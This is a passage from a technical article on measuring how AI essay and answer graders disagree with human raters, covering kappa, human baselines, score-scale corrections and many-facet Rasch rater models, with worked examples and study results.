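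The split works less well on the full five-point scale. Quantity disagreement is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two raters' shares of each score, which is 30% for A and 0% for B. A disagrees with people on 90% of the answers and B on 60%, so subtracting quantity disagreement leaves each with an allocation disagreement of 60%. A's is as high as B's because A turns 5s into 4s and 4s into 3s, so most of the 4s it removes are replaced by former 5s. The method treats the scores as unordered labels, so it counts these replacements as allocation disagreement instead of as part of one shift down the scale.

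Even with two labels, quantity disagreement can reflect a different standard, not just greater severity. A grader that agreed with people except that it failed every essay with a spelling mistake would be applying a different standard, but it would show only quantity disagreement.

The Stuart–Maxwell test checks whether two raters differ in how often they use each label by more than chance would explain. Stuart published it in 1955 and Maxwell published an equivalent version in 1970, according to *Extending the Stuart-Maxwell Test to Account for Ordinal Category Levels* (2021), which adds a version for ordered scores because the original ignores their order. The test takes the difference between the raters' totals for each label and compares these differences with the variation expected from the number of items on which the raters disagree. With two labels, such as pass and fail, the result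 is the squared difference between the number of items only the first rater passes and the number only the second passes, divided by the sum of those numbers. If only the grader passes 30 essays and only people pass 70, the result is 40²/100, or 16. Chance alone would give a result above 3.84 only one time in twenty. For A the result is 2²/2, or 2, so ten answers are too few to establish that it is harsher. For B it is 0, and would stay 0 with ten thousand answers in the same proportions.

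### Why kappa mixes the two causes

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement that two raters reach with the agreement they would reach by chance if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the pass-or-fail version of the example, observed agreement is 0.80 for both graders. Chance agreement is 0.56 for A and 0.52 for B, so kappa is 0.55 for A and 0.58 for B. These figures don't show that A needs a lower threshold and B needs replacing. On the full scale, kappa is −0.11 for A and 0.23 for B, which ranks the worse grader higher. A weighted kappa that penalises each miss by the square of its size ranks the graders correctly, with 0.75 for A and 0.36 for B, but it still combines offset, spread and correlation in one number.

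Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose a grader recognises 90% of unsafe answers and 90% of safe ones. If half the answers are unsafe, its kappa is 0.80. If 5% are unsafe, its kappa is 0.43. The grader agrees with people 90% of the time in both cases, but kappa is lower in the second because two raters who usually say "safe" will often agree by chance. For this reason, StatsDirect's *Agreement of Categorical Measurements* advises against comparing kappas from different studies.

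Norman and colleagues ran into an extreme case with RewardBench, one of the three benchmarks in their study, which pairs a good answer with a bad one. The usual way of loading it puts the good answer first every time, so the correct label never varies and kappa is 0 for any grader, however accurate. After they shuffled the positions, the 21 graders had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

In the study's roughly 541,000 judgments, exact agreement was always higher than kappa. The average gap was about 10 percentage points on RewardBench, about 24 on JudgeBench, and 38.6 (range 33.8 to 41.3) on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. Norman and colleagues attribute the MT-Bench gap to chance agreement, but chance explains only a small part of it. With three equally common labels (first answer better, second better, tie), chance agreement is one-third, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, but they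 report about 0.48. Much of the gap probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which their exact-agreement figure leaves out and their kappa apparently includes. The RewardBench gap is about what the chance correction should produce.

The most useful figure to report alongside a kappa is the full table of counts, because readers can work out any other agreement measure from it. *CoworkerBench* reports 92.9% exact agreement and a kappa of 0.70 for its AI grader, which together imply that chance alone would produce 76% agreement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports two alternatives to kappa for its two human annotators, who agreed on 92% of 200 pairs of answers and both called 183 of the pairs equivalent. If the disagreements were all between "equivalent" and some other label, Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.1. PABAK, which assumes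 that two labels are equally common, is 0.84, and Gwet's AC1, whose chance term stays small when one label dominates, is 0.92. But PABAK is just twice the exact agreement minus one, and a rater who wrote "equivalent" every time would score well on it.

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive items and the share of negative items that the grader gets right, so it doesn't change with the mix of labels. In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 answers broke the rules. One grader caught 76% of these and cleared 85% of the rest, while the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second grader scores higher on plain accuracy (90% to 85%) and on kappa calculated from the same counts (0.42 to 0.38), but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). Collot and colleagues assume that the reference labels are true, but human labels often aren't.

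### Noise in the human scores

Suppose a grader's scores match the true quality of every item exactly, with a standard deviation of 1, and a human rater's scores are the true quality plus random noise with a variance of 0.5. The mean squared difference between them is 0.5, all of it from the human's noise. But the human scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.22, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.82. The split attributes 0.05 of the difference to spread and 0.45 to the correlation term, so the perfect grader seems to compress the scale and apply a different standard.

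Adding a second human rater reveals the mistake. The mean squared difference between two equally severe raters with this much noise would be 1.0. One rater's noise adds half of that, 0.5, to any comparison, which accounts for the grader's entire error.

The same idea gives a correction for the correlation. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that isn't noise. If the errors on the two sides are independent:

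observed r = underlying r × √(reliability of human scores × reliability of grader's scores)

The correlation between two independent raters' scores estimates R, the reliability of a single rater. The average of k raters' scores has a reliability of k·R / (1 + (k − 1)·R).

In Narayanan's analysis of SummEval, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored the coherence of the 1,600 summaries, and its scores correlated at 0.568 with the average of the three experts' ratings. One expert's reliability was 0.559, so the average of three has a reliability of 0.792. Dividing 0.568 by √0.792 corrects for the unreliability of that average and gives 0.64. The expected correlation with a single expert is only 0.48. Only the human ratings need this correction, because Narayanan took the scores directly from the model's probabilities for each number, which removes the randomness of sampling.

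Noise therefore explains some of the shortfall from 1, but not most of it. The corrected figure is probably a little low because the experts had seen one another's scores, which inflates their measured reliability and makes the correction too small. A more basic limitation is that the formula treats every difference between raters as noise, so if two experts consistently value different things, the correction removes a real disagreement about standards.

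### When the human reference causes the disagreement

Human scores can be consistent and still be the wrong ones to compare a grader with. Five crowdworkers also rated the SummEval summaries, with the same instructions as the experts. Averaged over four criteria, the Qwen grader's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random, and correcting for noise barely changes the 0.04.

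A flaw in the grader doesn't explain the disagreement with the crowdworkers either, because the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the grader did. Narayanan also found that differences between the 16 summarising systems explained 18–34% of the variance in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which depended more on the news article being summarised. The study doesn't establish why, and the panels differed in procedure as well as expertise. But the result means that a figure for agreement "with humans" is hard to interpret without a description of who the humans were.

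The format of the question can also create disagreement. In a forced-choice task, raters must pick one label even when two seem reasonable. Suppose people and the grader both think a comment is toxic on one reading and harmless on another. If people choose "harmless" in such cases and the grader chooses "toxic", their ratings will differ even though they understand the comment in the same way. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proves that forced-choice answers can't reveal which labels raters found acceptable unless each combination of acceptable labels has its own option, such as a clearly defined "maybe".

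Its experiments covered 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. Each model rated every item ten times, both by picking one label and by picking all the labels that could reasonably apply. The models settled doubtful cases very differently. When a model judged a summary not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model. On toxicity, the forced-choice ratings ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. Measured against all the labels that people would accept, Mistral Small was best, and Claude's decisions about what to filter out were 30% less consistent with people's.

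But the existing datasets held only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate which other labels people would have accepted. They tried a range of assumptions, and the 30% figure depends on them, though the theorem doesn't. The remedy takes little data, since a sample of 100 items rated in both formats was enough to choose graders almost as well as complete data would. This kind of disagreement is closer to a shifted threshold than to a different standard, because both sides read the item the same way. But it affects only ambiguous items, so adding a constant to every score won't remove it.

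### A fair human baseline

A grader's agreement with people means little without a human baseline, which is the agreement between one human rater and others on the same items. The person and the grader have to be compared against the same kind of score, either one rater's or an average. If any two people's scores correlate at 0.50 and differ only because of random noise, one person's scores will correlate at 0.65 with the average of five others, because averaging cancels some of the noise. A grader that correlates at 0.60 with that average is worse than a typical person, but it will look better if its score is compared with the 0.50 between two people.

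*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* makes this mismatched comparison. It compares the AI grader's correlation with the average of 16 experts to the correlations between individual experts in 120 pairs, and concludes that the grader tracks expert opinion more consistently than one expert tracks another. SummEval allows a fairer comparison. On coherence, one expert's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the average of the other two, while the grader's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the average of all three. On relevance, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.59. The experts saw one another's scores, which probably raised the correlations between them.

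He, Shan and colleagues (2026) examined how much the choice of baseline matters in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They reanalysed three sets of ratings from software engineering: 1,163 code summaries with three raters each, 400 commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change to a program) with six raters each, and 124 pieces of code rated for readability by nine people. Each original study had compared AI graders with a pooled label, which combines all the human ratings into a single score. He, Shan and colleagues took the best grader from each study and sorted the items by how much people agreed on them.

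Half of the commit messages were contested on the criterion "Why", which concerns how well the message explains the reason for a change. On those 200 messages, GPT-4 seemed to do better than people:

| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.40 |
| One person with the median of the other five | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 with the median of all six | 0.63 |

The lead was 0.23 over the usual baseline but only 0.06 over the matched one, and a lead of 0.06 could be due to chance. It fell to 0.03 when three of the raters determined which messages were contested and the other three provided the scores.

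That second precaution is needed because an item counts as contested when its raters gave different scores, partly by chance, so those raters are bound to show poor agreement on it. The grader's scores played no part in the selection, so its agreement isn't lowered in the same way. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led people by 0.43 on how well a summary covers the code's content, even with the matched baseline. He and colleagues then put a human rater in the grader's place and let the other two raters determine which summaries were contested. The human "grader" led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 under the same conditions. Most or all of GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage could therefore come from how the items were selected.

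Across all items, the matched human baseline was higher than the grader's agreement in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30. The difference for readability could be due to chance. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the older graders.

Alpha can mislead even when the comparison is restricted to items on which people agree. On the 85 messages where all six people gave the same score for "Why", the three newer models and two systems that combine several AI graders had alphas between −0.33 and 0.30. He et al. attribute these low values to the skewed scores on those items. Like kappa, alpha falls when one score dominates, so a grader can match people on most of these items and still appear to agree with them no better than chance.

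## Correcting the scale and measuring what disagreement remains

With paired scores and a human baseline, we can test whether a grader disagrees with people because it uses the scale differently. If so, a correction worked out on some of the items should bring the grader's other scores about as close to people's as one person's scores are to another's. The test has four steps:

1. Split the human-scored items at random into an anchor set and a test set.
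2. Use the anchor set to fit a correction, which is a rule for turning each of the grader's scores into an estimate of the human score.
3. Apply the correction to the test set and measure the residual disagreement, meaning the disagreement that is left.
4. On the same test items, measure how far one person's scores are from other people's.

If the residual disagreement is much larger than the human figure, the grader has a different standard or its scores are noisy. If it is close to the human figure, the grader mostly just used the scale differently. But a very consistent grader can also match the human figure with a somewhat different standard, because its scores lack the noise in one person's scores.

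### What each correction can repair

Call the grader's score j and the corrected score g(j). The simplest correction is a constant shift:

g(j) = j + c

Here c is the human average minus the grader's average on the anchor set. Shifting the grader's scores by c corrects an offset that is the same for weak and strong work.

Linear rescaling also stretches or squeezes the scores:

g(j) = a + b·j

The usual choice of a and b minimizes the squared error on the anchor set. The slope b is then the correlation between the human and grader scores, multiplied by the human standard deviation and divided by the grader's. Linear rescaling can undo compression that is uniform across the scale.

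Isotonic regression picks the rule with the smallest squared error among those under which the corrected score never falls as the raw score rises. It starts by replacing each raw score with the average human score of the anchor items that received it. If a higher raw score has a lower human average, the method merges the two groups and repeats this until the averages no longer fall. It can correct for unevenly placed thresholds.

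The formula for quantile matching is:

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of the grader's scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ gives the lowest score with at least that share of the human scores at or below it. In the ten-answer example, 30% of grader A's scores are 1 and 30% of the human scores are 2 or lower, so A's 1s become 2s. Quantile matching corrects offsets, compression and uneven thresholds if the grader ranks the answers in the right order.

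The mean squared differences from the human scores in that example are:

| | Uncorrected | Shift | Linear | Isotonic | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Grader B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 2.00 |

Isotonic regression seems to remove almost half of B's error. The answers that B scored 1, 2 and 3 have human averages of 3, 3 and 2.67, so the method merges them and gives them all 2.83. But we fitted each correction in the table to the same human scores that we compare it with. If we instead leave out one answer at a time, fit the linear correction on the other nine and apply it to the missing one, the error is 0.13 for A and 2.02 for B. Ignoring B and guessing the average human score of the other nine answers gives an error of 1.93.

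A shift, isotonic regression and quantile matching never reverse the order of two items. Linear rescaling doesn't either, unless its slope is negative, in which case it reverses the whole ranking. These corrections can create ties but can't break existing ones.

A correction can also succeed by one measure and fail by another. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) recommends checking separately whether the corrected average is right, how far individual scores are from the reference scores, and whether the two distributions match. A rule that gives every item the human average passes only the first check. Quantile matching is designed to make the distributions match, so apart from ties and sampling error, it passes the third check no matter how poor the grader is.

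### Large offsets and similar correlations

Sunkavalli's audit of essay graders shows how much of a real grader's error a correction can remove. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting scores. Twelve graders from four companies scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English-language essays from the public ASAP collection. Each grader scored each essay three times.

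On the Brazilian essays, which people had scored from 0 to 1,000, the graders' averages ranged from 30 points above the human average (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below it (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6). Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, and correlation barely distinguished the most lenient grader (0.50) from the most severe (0.53). On the English essays, the averages of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the score range, while the graders' averages spanned 15–33% of it.

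Sunkavalli tested the corrections after the registered analysis, so these results are exploratory. In each of 200 random splits, 100 Brazilian essays served as anchors and 400 others as the test set. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared difference), averaged over the graders.

| Correction | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Constant shift | 160 |
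| Linear rescaling | 154 |
| Quantile matching | 178 |

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of quantile matching to overfitting, meaning that the rule fitted chance patterns in the 100 anchors. A simpler explanation is that quantile matching, unlike the best linear rescaling, doesn't pull uncertain scores towards the average. It gives the grader the same average and spread as people, which leaves only the correlation term of the squared error, 2·s²·(1 − r), where s is the human standard deviation and r is the correlation. The best linear rescaling leaves s²·(1 − r²), which is smaller unless r is 1.

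Sunkavalli equates 133 points with 0.74 human standard deviations, so s is about 180. The graders' average correlation is about 0.515. With these values, the two formulas predict errors of 177 for quantile matching and 154 for linear rescaling, almost exactly what the audit found. Overfitting therefore explains little of the difference.

By the same calculation, giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180 points. The uncorrected graders did worse than that on average, quantile matching did about as well, and linear rescaling was only 14% better. Linear rescaling also produces scores with only r times the human spread, so with these correlations it would rarely give a very high or very low score.

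With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. Shifting its scores by a constant cut the wrongful fails to 10% but raised the wrongful passes to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. Linear rescaling gave the same figures. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the graders should make pass/fail decisions unassisted, even after correction.

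Each Brazilian essay has only one human score, so the last step of the test can't be run on them. Sunkavalli uses the English essays to estimate that two people would typically differ by about 131 points on this scale. Once each grader's average offset is removed, the twelve errors range from 153 to 180, all above that estimate. Randomness in the graders' scores explains little of the excess, because the variance between repeated runs is 1,877 squared points, less than a tenth of the squared error left by linear rescaling. So the graders probably have different standards, unless the Brazilian human scores are noisier than the English ones. They may be, since they come from online correction platforms that don't identify the raters.

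### Regression to the mean

A shift is enough if the grader's offset is the same for weak and strong essays. Sorting the essays by their human scores and comparing the averages in each group gives a misleading answer because of regression to the mean, since the essays at the top got there partly by luck.

Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and the noise in one person's scores has a variance of 0.5. True quality then accounts for two-thirds of the variance in that person's scores. Essays the person scored 1.5 points above average are, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. A grader that measured true quality perfectly would look half a point too harsh on those essays and half a point too lenient on essays the person scored 1.5 points below average.

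Sorting the essays by one rater's scores and using a second rater's as the reference solves the problem, because the first rater's random errors then don't affect the comparison. The second rater's scores for the top group would also average 1 point above the mean, so the perfect grader would show no offset.

Sunkavalli ran this check on the four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters. On two of the sets, all eleven graders still scored weak essays relatively high and strong ones relatively low, so the compression there is real. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth, which consists of long narratives, showed the reverse. As a control, Sunkavalli compared the first rater with the second. On the two sets with compression, the first rater's scores showed the opposite pattern, as chance error in the scores used to sort the essays should produce.

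Anyone who chooses anchor essays because people gave them extreme scores will have the same problem, as will anyone who selects items on which people disagreed. In the analysis by He and colleagues, selecting contested code summaries led a human rater to outperform other people on them.

### Seventeen corrections compared

Subasic and colleagues compared 17 corrections on five datasets, all with five-point scales. Their main tests used four graders: GPT-5, Kimi K3, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B. They kept 30% of the items for testing and ran everything three times. Fourteen of the 17 methods reduced the error by more than chance would explain. Quantile matching ranked first overall and cut the error by 31%. Some of the methods can reorder items, but the median rank correlation with people stayed at 0.494, so in practice those methods were also correcting the scale.

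The choice of method made little difference to the error in individual scores. The median error was 0.53 points for quantile matching, 0.55 for linear rescaling and 0.57 for isotonic regression. Quantile matching had a clearer lead in matching the two distributions, which it is designed to do. The comparison may also favor methods that learn from one anchor at a time, as this version of quantile matching does. The results for these methods appear to be taken from the point where they did best on the test items, whereas isotonic regression was tried only once.

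Correction also brought small models closer to large ones. GPT-OSS-20b's extra error compared with GPT-5 shrank by an average of 84% across the methods, which suggests that much of it came from how the small model used the scale. But some of these methods pull doubtful scores towards the average, which also reduces the error caused by poor ranking. The narrower gap therefore doesn't prove that the small model ranks items as well as the large one.

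Subasic and colleagues measured how much corrected scores differed from human scores, but not how much human graders differed from one another. Their results show how much a correction helps, but we can't tell from them whether the remaining half-point difference is ordinary human disagreement.

### Comparing the remainder with people

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) comes closer to a complete version of the test. Rangel and Davalos had 22 models score essays by American school students on a scale from 1 to 6. The 18 models with openly available weights scored 1,000 essays each, and all 18 compressed the scale. They gave 97% of the essays a 2, 3 or 4, while people gave those scores to 85%. The typical model's scores were 0.62 times as spread out as the human scores.

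The correction used five cut-points, each marking where one human score ends and the next begins. Rangel and Davalos chose them to maximise weighted kappa on the anchor set, then measured weighted kappa on the remaining essays, averaging over 40 random splits. With 100 anchors, the results were:

| Scores used | Weighted kappa with people |
|---|---|
| Best model, corrected | 0.538 |
| Average of the three best models, corrected | 0.621 |
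| Essay length alone | 0.688 |
| Three best models plus length | 0.758 |
| One person with another | 0.745 |

The models still fell well short of people after their scales were corrected. The best single model had scored 0.604 across all 1,000 essays without correction, so cut-points fitted on 100 essays seem to have made its result slightly worse. Rangel and Davalos point out that cut-points can do little for a model that gives only whole scores, nearly all of them 2, 3 or 4. Averaging three models gives a finer scale and a better result.

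Adding essay length closed the gap. For one split, the formula was −6.91 + 0.57 × the models' average score + 1.39 × the natural logarithm of the number of words. For a 610-word essay that all three models scored 3, this gives about 3.7. That falls between the third and fourth cut-points (3.43 and 4.08), so the corrected score is 4, compared with a human score of 5.

Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration, not ability, limits how well the models score essays. Their results support this only if "calibration" includes adding length to the scoring formula. A formula that includes length can put a long essay above a short one that the models scored higher, which no correction of the scale can do. Human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with length, compared with 0.42 for the typical model. People may reward length itself, or longer essays may have merits that the models miss. Either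 way, the models' scores differed from people's in more than scale. The human baseline of 0.745 comes from earlier work on the dataset, not from these 1,000 essays, so small differences from it mean little.

Linear corrections don't change correlations, so much of the test requires no fitting. Mukherjee and colleagues had five AI graders score 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, with three human raters per answer. The average correlation between one grader and one person was 0.42 on whether an answer met checkable requirements of the task, compared with 0.47 between two people. The corresponding figures were 0.21 and 0.36 on whether the language was acceptable, and 0.24 and 0.36 on whether the answer contained made-up content. The graders used a narrower range than people on all three criteria. Rescaling would bring their agreement with people close to the human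 baseline on the first criterion but leave it well short on the other two.

The people who supply the baseline should see the same information as the grader. In Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues' *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three AI graders scored diagnoses of patients at a South African hospital, and isotonic regression matched their scores to 330 scores from expert panels. The experts had the full patient records, but the graders saw only the experts' diagnosis and the one to be scored, with the reasoning for each. A separate human panel therefore rescored 30 of the diagnoses under nearly the same conditions as the graders. This gives a fairer baseline, but only a rough one because it covers so few cases.

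### Shifting graders and people alike

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the comparison on 31 criteria for essays, chatbot replies and long answers. Three of their four main graders were language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The fourth, Jev, is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted score and writes no text. The human baseline was how often one rater's score equalled the rounded average of the other raters' scores.

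Before any correction, the graders matched the human score less often than this baseline, by an average of 13 percentage points across the criteria. The shortfall exceeded 15 points on 12 criteria. It tended to be larger where the graders' offset was more negative (rank correlation 0.92).

Rao and Callison-Burch then moved each grader's scores on each criterion up or down by whichever whole number of levels gave the most exact matches. In one version, they chose the shift for each item using only the other items. With those shifts, the graders averaged 5.7 points above the human baseline and were never more than 8.4 points below it.

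That comparison favors the graders. If a scale has three levels and people mostly give the top one, moving every score up a level gives nearly everything the top score, which would raise anyone's agreement. On one criterion, the fluency of chatbot replies, shifting the human raters' own scores raised the baseline from 70.9% to 87.2%.

When Rao and Callison-Burch gave both the graders and the people their best shift, the graders were at most 5 points below the baseline on 27 of the 31 criteria. On the other four they fell further short:

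- how informative a chatbot is over a whole conversation (16.2 points);
- the factual accuracy of long answers (12.7 points);
- how varied a chatbot's conversation is;
- how engaging a reply is, in one of two sets of chats.

They chose these shifts on the same items that they then scored, so the results are a little optimistic for both sides.

Some of the remaining disagreement on factual accuracy comes from mistakes by the human raters. One answer included the false statement that an SD card "doesn't require a power supply". One human rater called the answer mostly accurate and two called it entirely accurate, while all the AI graders called it partially accurate. The test can show that a grader and the human raters disagree, but not which of them is right.

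Exact agreement can also make a correction look more complete than it is. On essays by learners of English, adding one level to all of Jev's scores raised its exact agreement with people from 13.4% to 50.4%, almost the human baseline of 51.4%. Its weighted kappa rose only from 0.15 to 0.34, compared with 0.50 between two people. The shift corrected the offset, but Jev's scores were still compressed and still ranked the essays differently from people's scores.

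For the same essays, the offset can depend on how researchers round the human scores. Each essay had two ratings per criterion, and 47% of the averages fell halfway between two levels. Rounding these up, as Rao and Callison-Burch did, adds 0.23 levels to the average human score. They also tested Decider, a classifier from Perplexity that works like Jev. Its offset was −0.46 levels with halves rounded up, −0.23 against the unrounded averages, and almost exactly 0 with halves rounded down. The other graders' offsets stayed negative under both rounding rules. Since either rule changes the offset, unrounded averages are the safest reference for estimating it.

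### When to correct a grader and when to stop

These results suggest fitting both a constant shift and a linear rescaling on the anchor set, and using the linear rescaling only if it is clearly better on the test set. The next step is to compare the corrected grader with two figures on the same test items: the human baseline, and the error from giving every item the anchor set's average human score. How close the grader should come to the human baseline depends on the use, and is best decided before seeing the results.

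If the corrected grader is close to the baseline, the corrected scores are good enough to use. If it is well short, averaging several runs on each item will reduce the noise. If that doesn't close the gap, the grader probably ranks the items differently from people, and further work on the scale won't help. The slope of the linear correction can give an early warning of this problem. Morandi recommends looking into the grader's prompt, instead of correcting the scores, once the slope is probably below about 0.3. When the grader's scores and people's have similar spreads, the slope is roughly the correlation, so a slope that low means the two sets of scores are only weakly related.

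The rule can fail if there are too few anchors. Estimating the shift from n anchors multiplies the squared error on new items by about 1 + 1/n, so extra anchors soon do little to reduce that error. In Sunkavalli's audit, the typical error after a shift was 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. But the estimated shift is typically wrong by about 50 points with 10 anchors, compared with about 16 with 100, and a 50-point error matters a great deal near a pass mark.

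More flexible corrections need more data. Morandi compared a linear correction with a neural network on scores from an artificial grader, using GPT-4's scores instead of people's as the reference. The linear correction did about as well or better with 100 anchors, but the network did better with 1,500. When each of several rubrics has only about five anchors, Morandi suggests estimating the corrections together, so that data from each rubric helps estimate the corrections for the others. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping at a fixed 100 or 200 anchors worked better than any of five automatic stopping rules.

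A single correction can also fail when it covers several kinds of task. None of Subasic and colleagues' methods worked well on BiGGen Bench, a dataset that covers nine abilities and has a separate rubric for each item. They attribute this to the mixture of tasks, which is plausible, but they didn't test it by fitting a separate correction for each ability.

Rao and Callison-Burch provide clearer evidence from two sets of chats, where they used the same wording to ask how engaging a reply was. Adding one level to the scores raised the graders' exact agreement with people from at most 27% to at least 69% on one set, but lowered it on the other. When Sunkavalli's graders switched from a rubric with five separate scores to one with a single overall score, their severity on the same Brazilian essays changed by −0.79 to +0.41 human standard deviations, depending on the grader. A correction therefore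 applies only to the task, rubric and model version on which it was fitted.

A single shift fails when the offset varies with quality. On the learners' essays, Jev's offset was −1.02 levels for the weakest group and −1.63 for the strongest. Regression to the mean can't explain all of this difference. When one rater's score is one level higher, the other's is on average half a level higher, so the reliability is about 0.50 for a single rating and about 0.67 for the average of two. A grader that doesn't compress the scale should therefore score an essay about 0.67 levels higher for each extra level in that average. Jev's figure was 0.37, and none of the three language models exceeded 0.44. A single shift that corrects their average scores would still leave the strongest essays scored too low and the weakest too high.

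## Fitting rater models that separate severity from standards

Shifting or rescaling scores corrects one grader on one kind of score. This becomes awkward when graders score several criteria, when different people score different essays, or when some criteria are harder than others. Rater models estimate all of these influences together. Psychometricians, who specialize in educational and psychological measurement, developed these models for human examiners, but an AI grader can be included as another rater. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that established frameworks for automated scoring already treat machines as raters and require evidence of their agreement, severity and fairness.

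### The many-facet Rasch model

The most widely used rater model is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. A facet is anything that affects a score, such as the work, the criterion or the rater. The model describes the choice between two neighbouring scores:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. The terms on the right are:

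- quality, which is how good the piece of work is;
- difficulty, which is how hard it is to score well on this criterion or test question (psychometricians say "item difficulty", where "item" means the question, not the piece of work);
- severity, which is how reluctant this rater is to give high scores;
- threshold_k, which is how hard the step from k−1 to k is for everyone.

All four terms are measured in logits. Adding one logit to the right-hand side multiplies the odds of the higher score by 2.72. Software searches for the values that make the observed ratings most probable. Only differences between the terms matter, so analysts must choose a zero point, for example by setting the average human severity to 0.

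Suppose an essay has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the thresholds for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds of a 2 against a 1 are 1 − (−1.5), or 2.5. The log-odds of a 3 against a 2, a 4 against a 3, and a 5 against a 4 are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Starting from 0 for a score of 1, the running totals for the five scores are 0, 2.5, 4, 4.5 and 4. Raising e to these powers gives 1, 12.2, 54.6, 90.0 and 54.6, and dividing each by their sum gives the probability of each score. For a rater with a severity of 1, each of the four log-odds is 1 lower.

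| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | 0.5% | 5.7% | 25.7% | 42.4% | 25.7% | 3.87 |
| Severity 1 | 5.4% | 24.4% | 40.3% | 24.4% | 5.4% | 3.00 |

One logit of severity lowers this essay's score by 0.87 points on average. It lowers the score of an essay with a quality of −1 by only 0.61 points (from 2.13 to 1.52), because scores can't fall below 1. So an offset that shrinks near the ends of the scale is not by itself evidence of a different standard.

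### What misfit means

A rater's severity lowers every piece of work by the same number of logits, so it can't change their order. The model therefore assumes that, apart from chance, all raters order the work alike. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (Wang, Wu and Qiu, 2025) points out that this amounts to assuming every rater is competent. When all raters score everything, a rater's estimated severity depends only on their total score. In the ten-answer example, grader B's total matched people's, so the model would give B the same severity as people, even though B put the worst answer near the top.

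B's mistakes would appear in the residuals. A residual is the score a rater gave minus the average score the fitted model predicts. For the essay in the table, the model predicts an average of 3.87 from the rater with a severity of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.88. If that rater gives a 1, the residual is −2.87, which is 3.3 standard deviations below the prediction. The square of 3.3 standard deviations is about 10.7, while these squares should average about 1.

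Two fit statistics summarise a rater's residuals. Outfit is the mean of the squared standardised residuals, so a few very unexpected scores can dominate it. Infit divides the sum of the squared residuals by the sum of the predicted variances, which gives less weight to unexpected scores on work where the predicted variance is small. Both are close to 1 for a rater whose scores fit the model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the conventional range of 0.5 to 1.5. Values above this range mean the scores are erratic, and values below it mean they are more predictable than the model implies, perhaps because the rater seldom leaves the middle of the scale.

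A high infit doesn't show what is wrong. Random noise raises it, and so does a steady preference for long essays.

A rater's residuals also depend on who else is in the panel, because the model estimates quality from all the raters' scores. Sunkavalli found this when measuring halo, the tendency for one overall impression to influence a rater's scores on separate criteria. Halo appears as a correlation between a rater's residuals on different criteria. For the same trained human raters, this correlation was 0.00–0.26 when the model contained only people and 0.36–0.59 when it also contained AI graders. The joint model gave no credible evidence that AI graders showed more halo than people, although an initial comparison had suggested they showed at least as much. In a panel of twelve AI graders and two people, any standard the AI graders share largely determines the estimated quality, so the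 people may look like the misfits.

If the threshold for a 3 is higher than the threshold for a 4, 3 is never the most likely score at any level of quality. Psychometricians call such thresholds disordered and usually fix them by merging neighbouring scores. Disordered thresholds are a fault in how the scale works and don't show that anyone has misjudged the work.

### Which terms describe the scale and which the standard

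Analysts can extend the basic model with terms for particular kinds of disagreement. A rater-by-criterion interaction lets a rater's severity differ between criteria. A rater-by-group interaction lets severity differ between kinds of work, such as essays by native speakers and essays by learners. Both measure differential rater functioning.

| Term | What it describes | Scale or standard |
|---|---|---|
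| Severity | The same shift, in logits, on all work | Scale |
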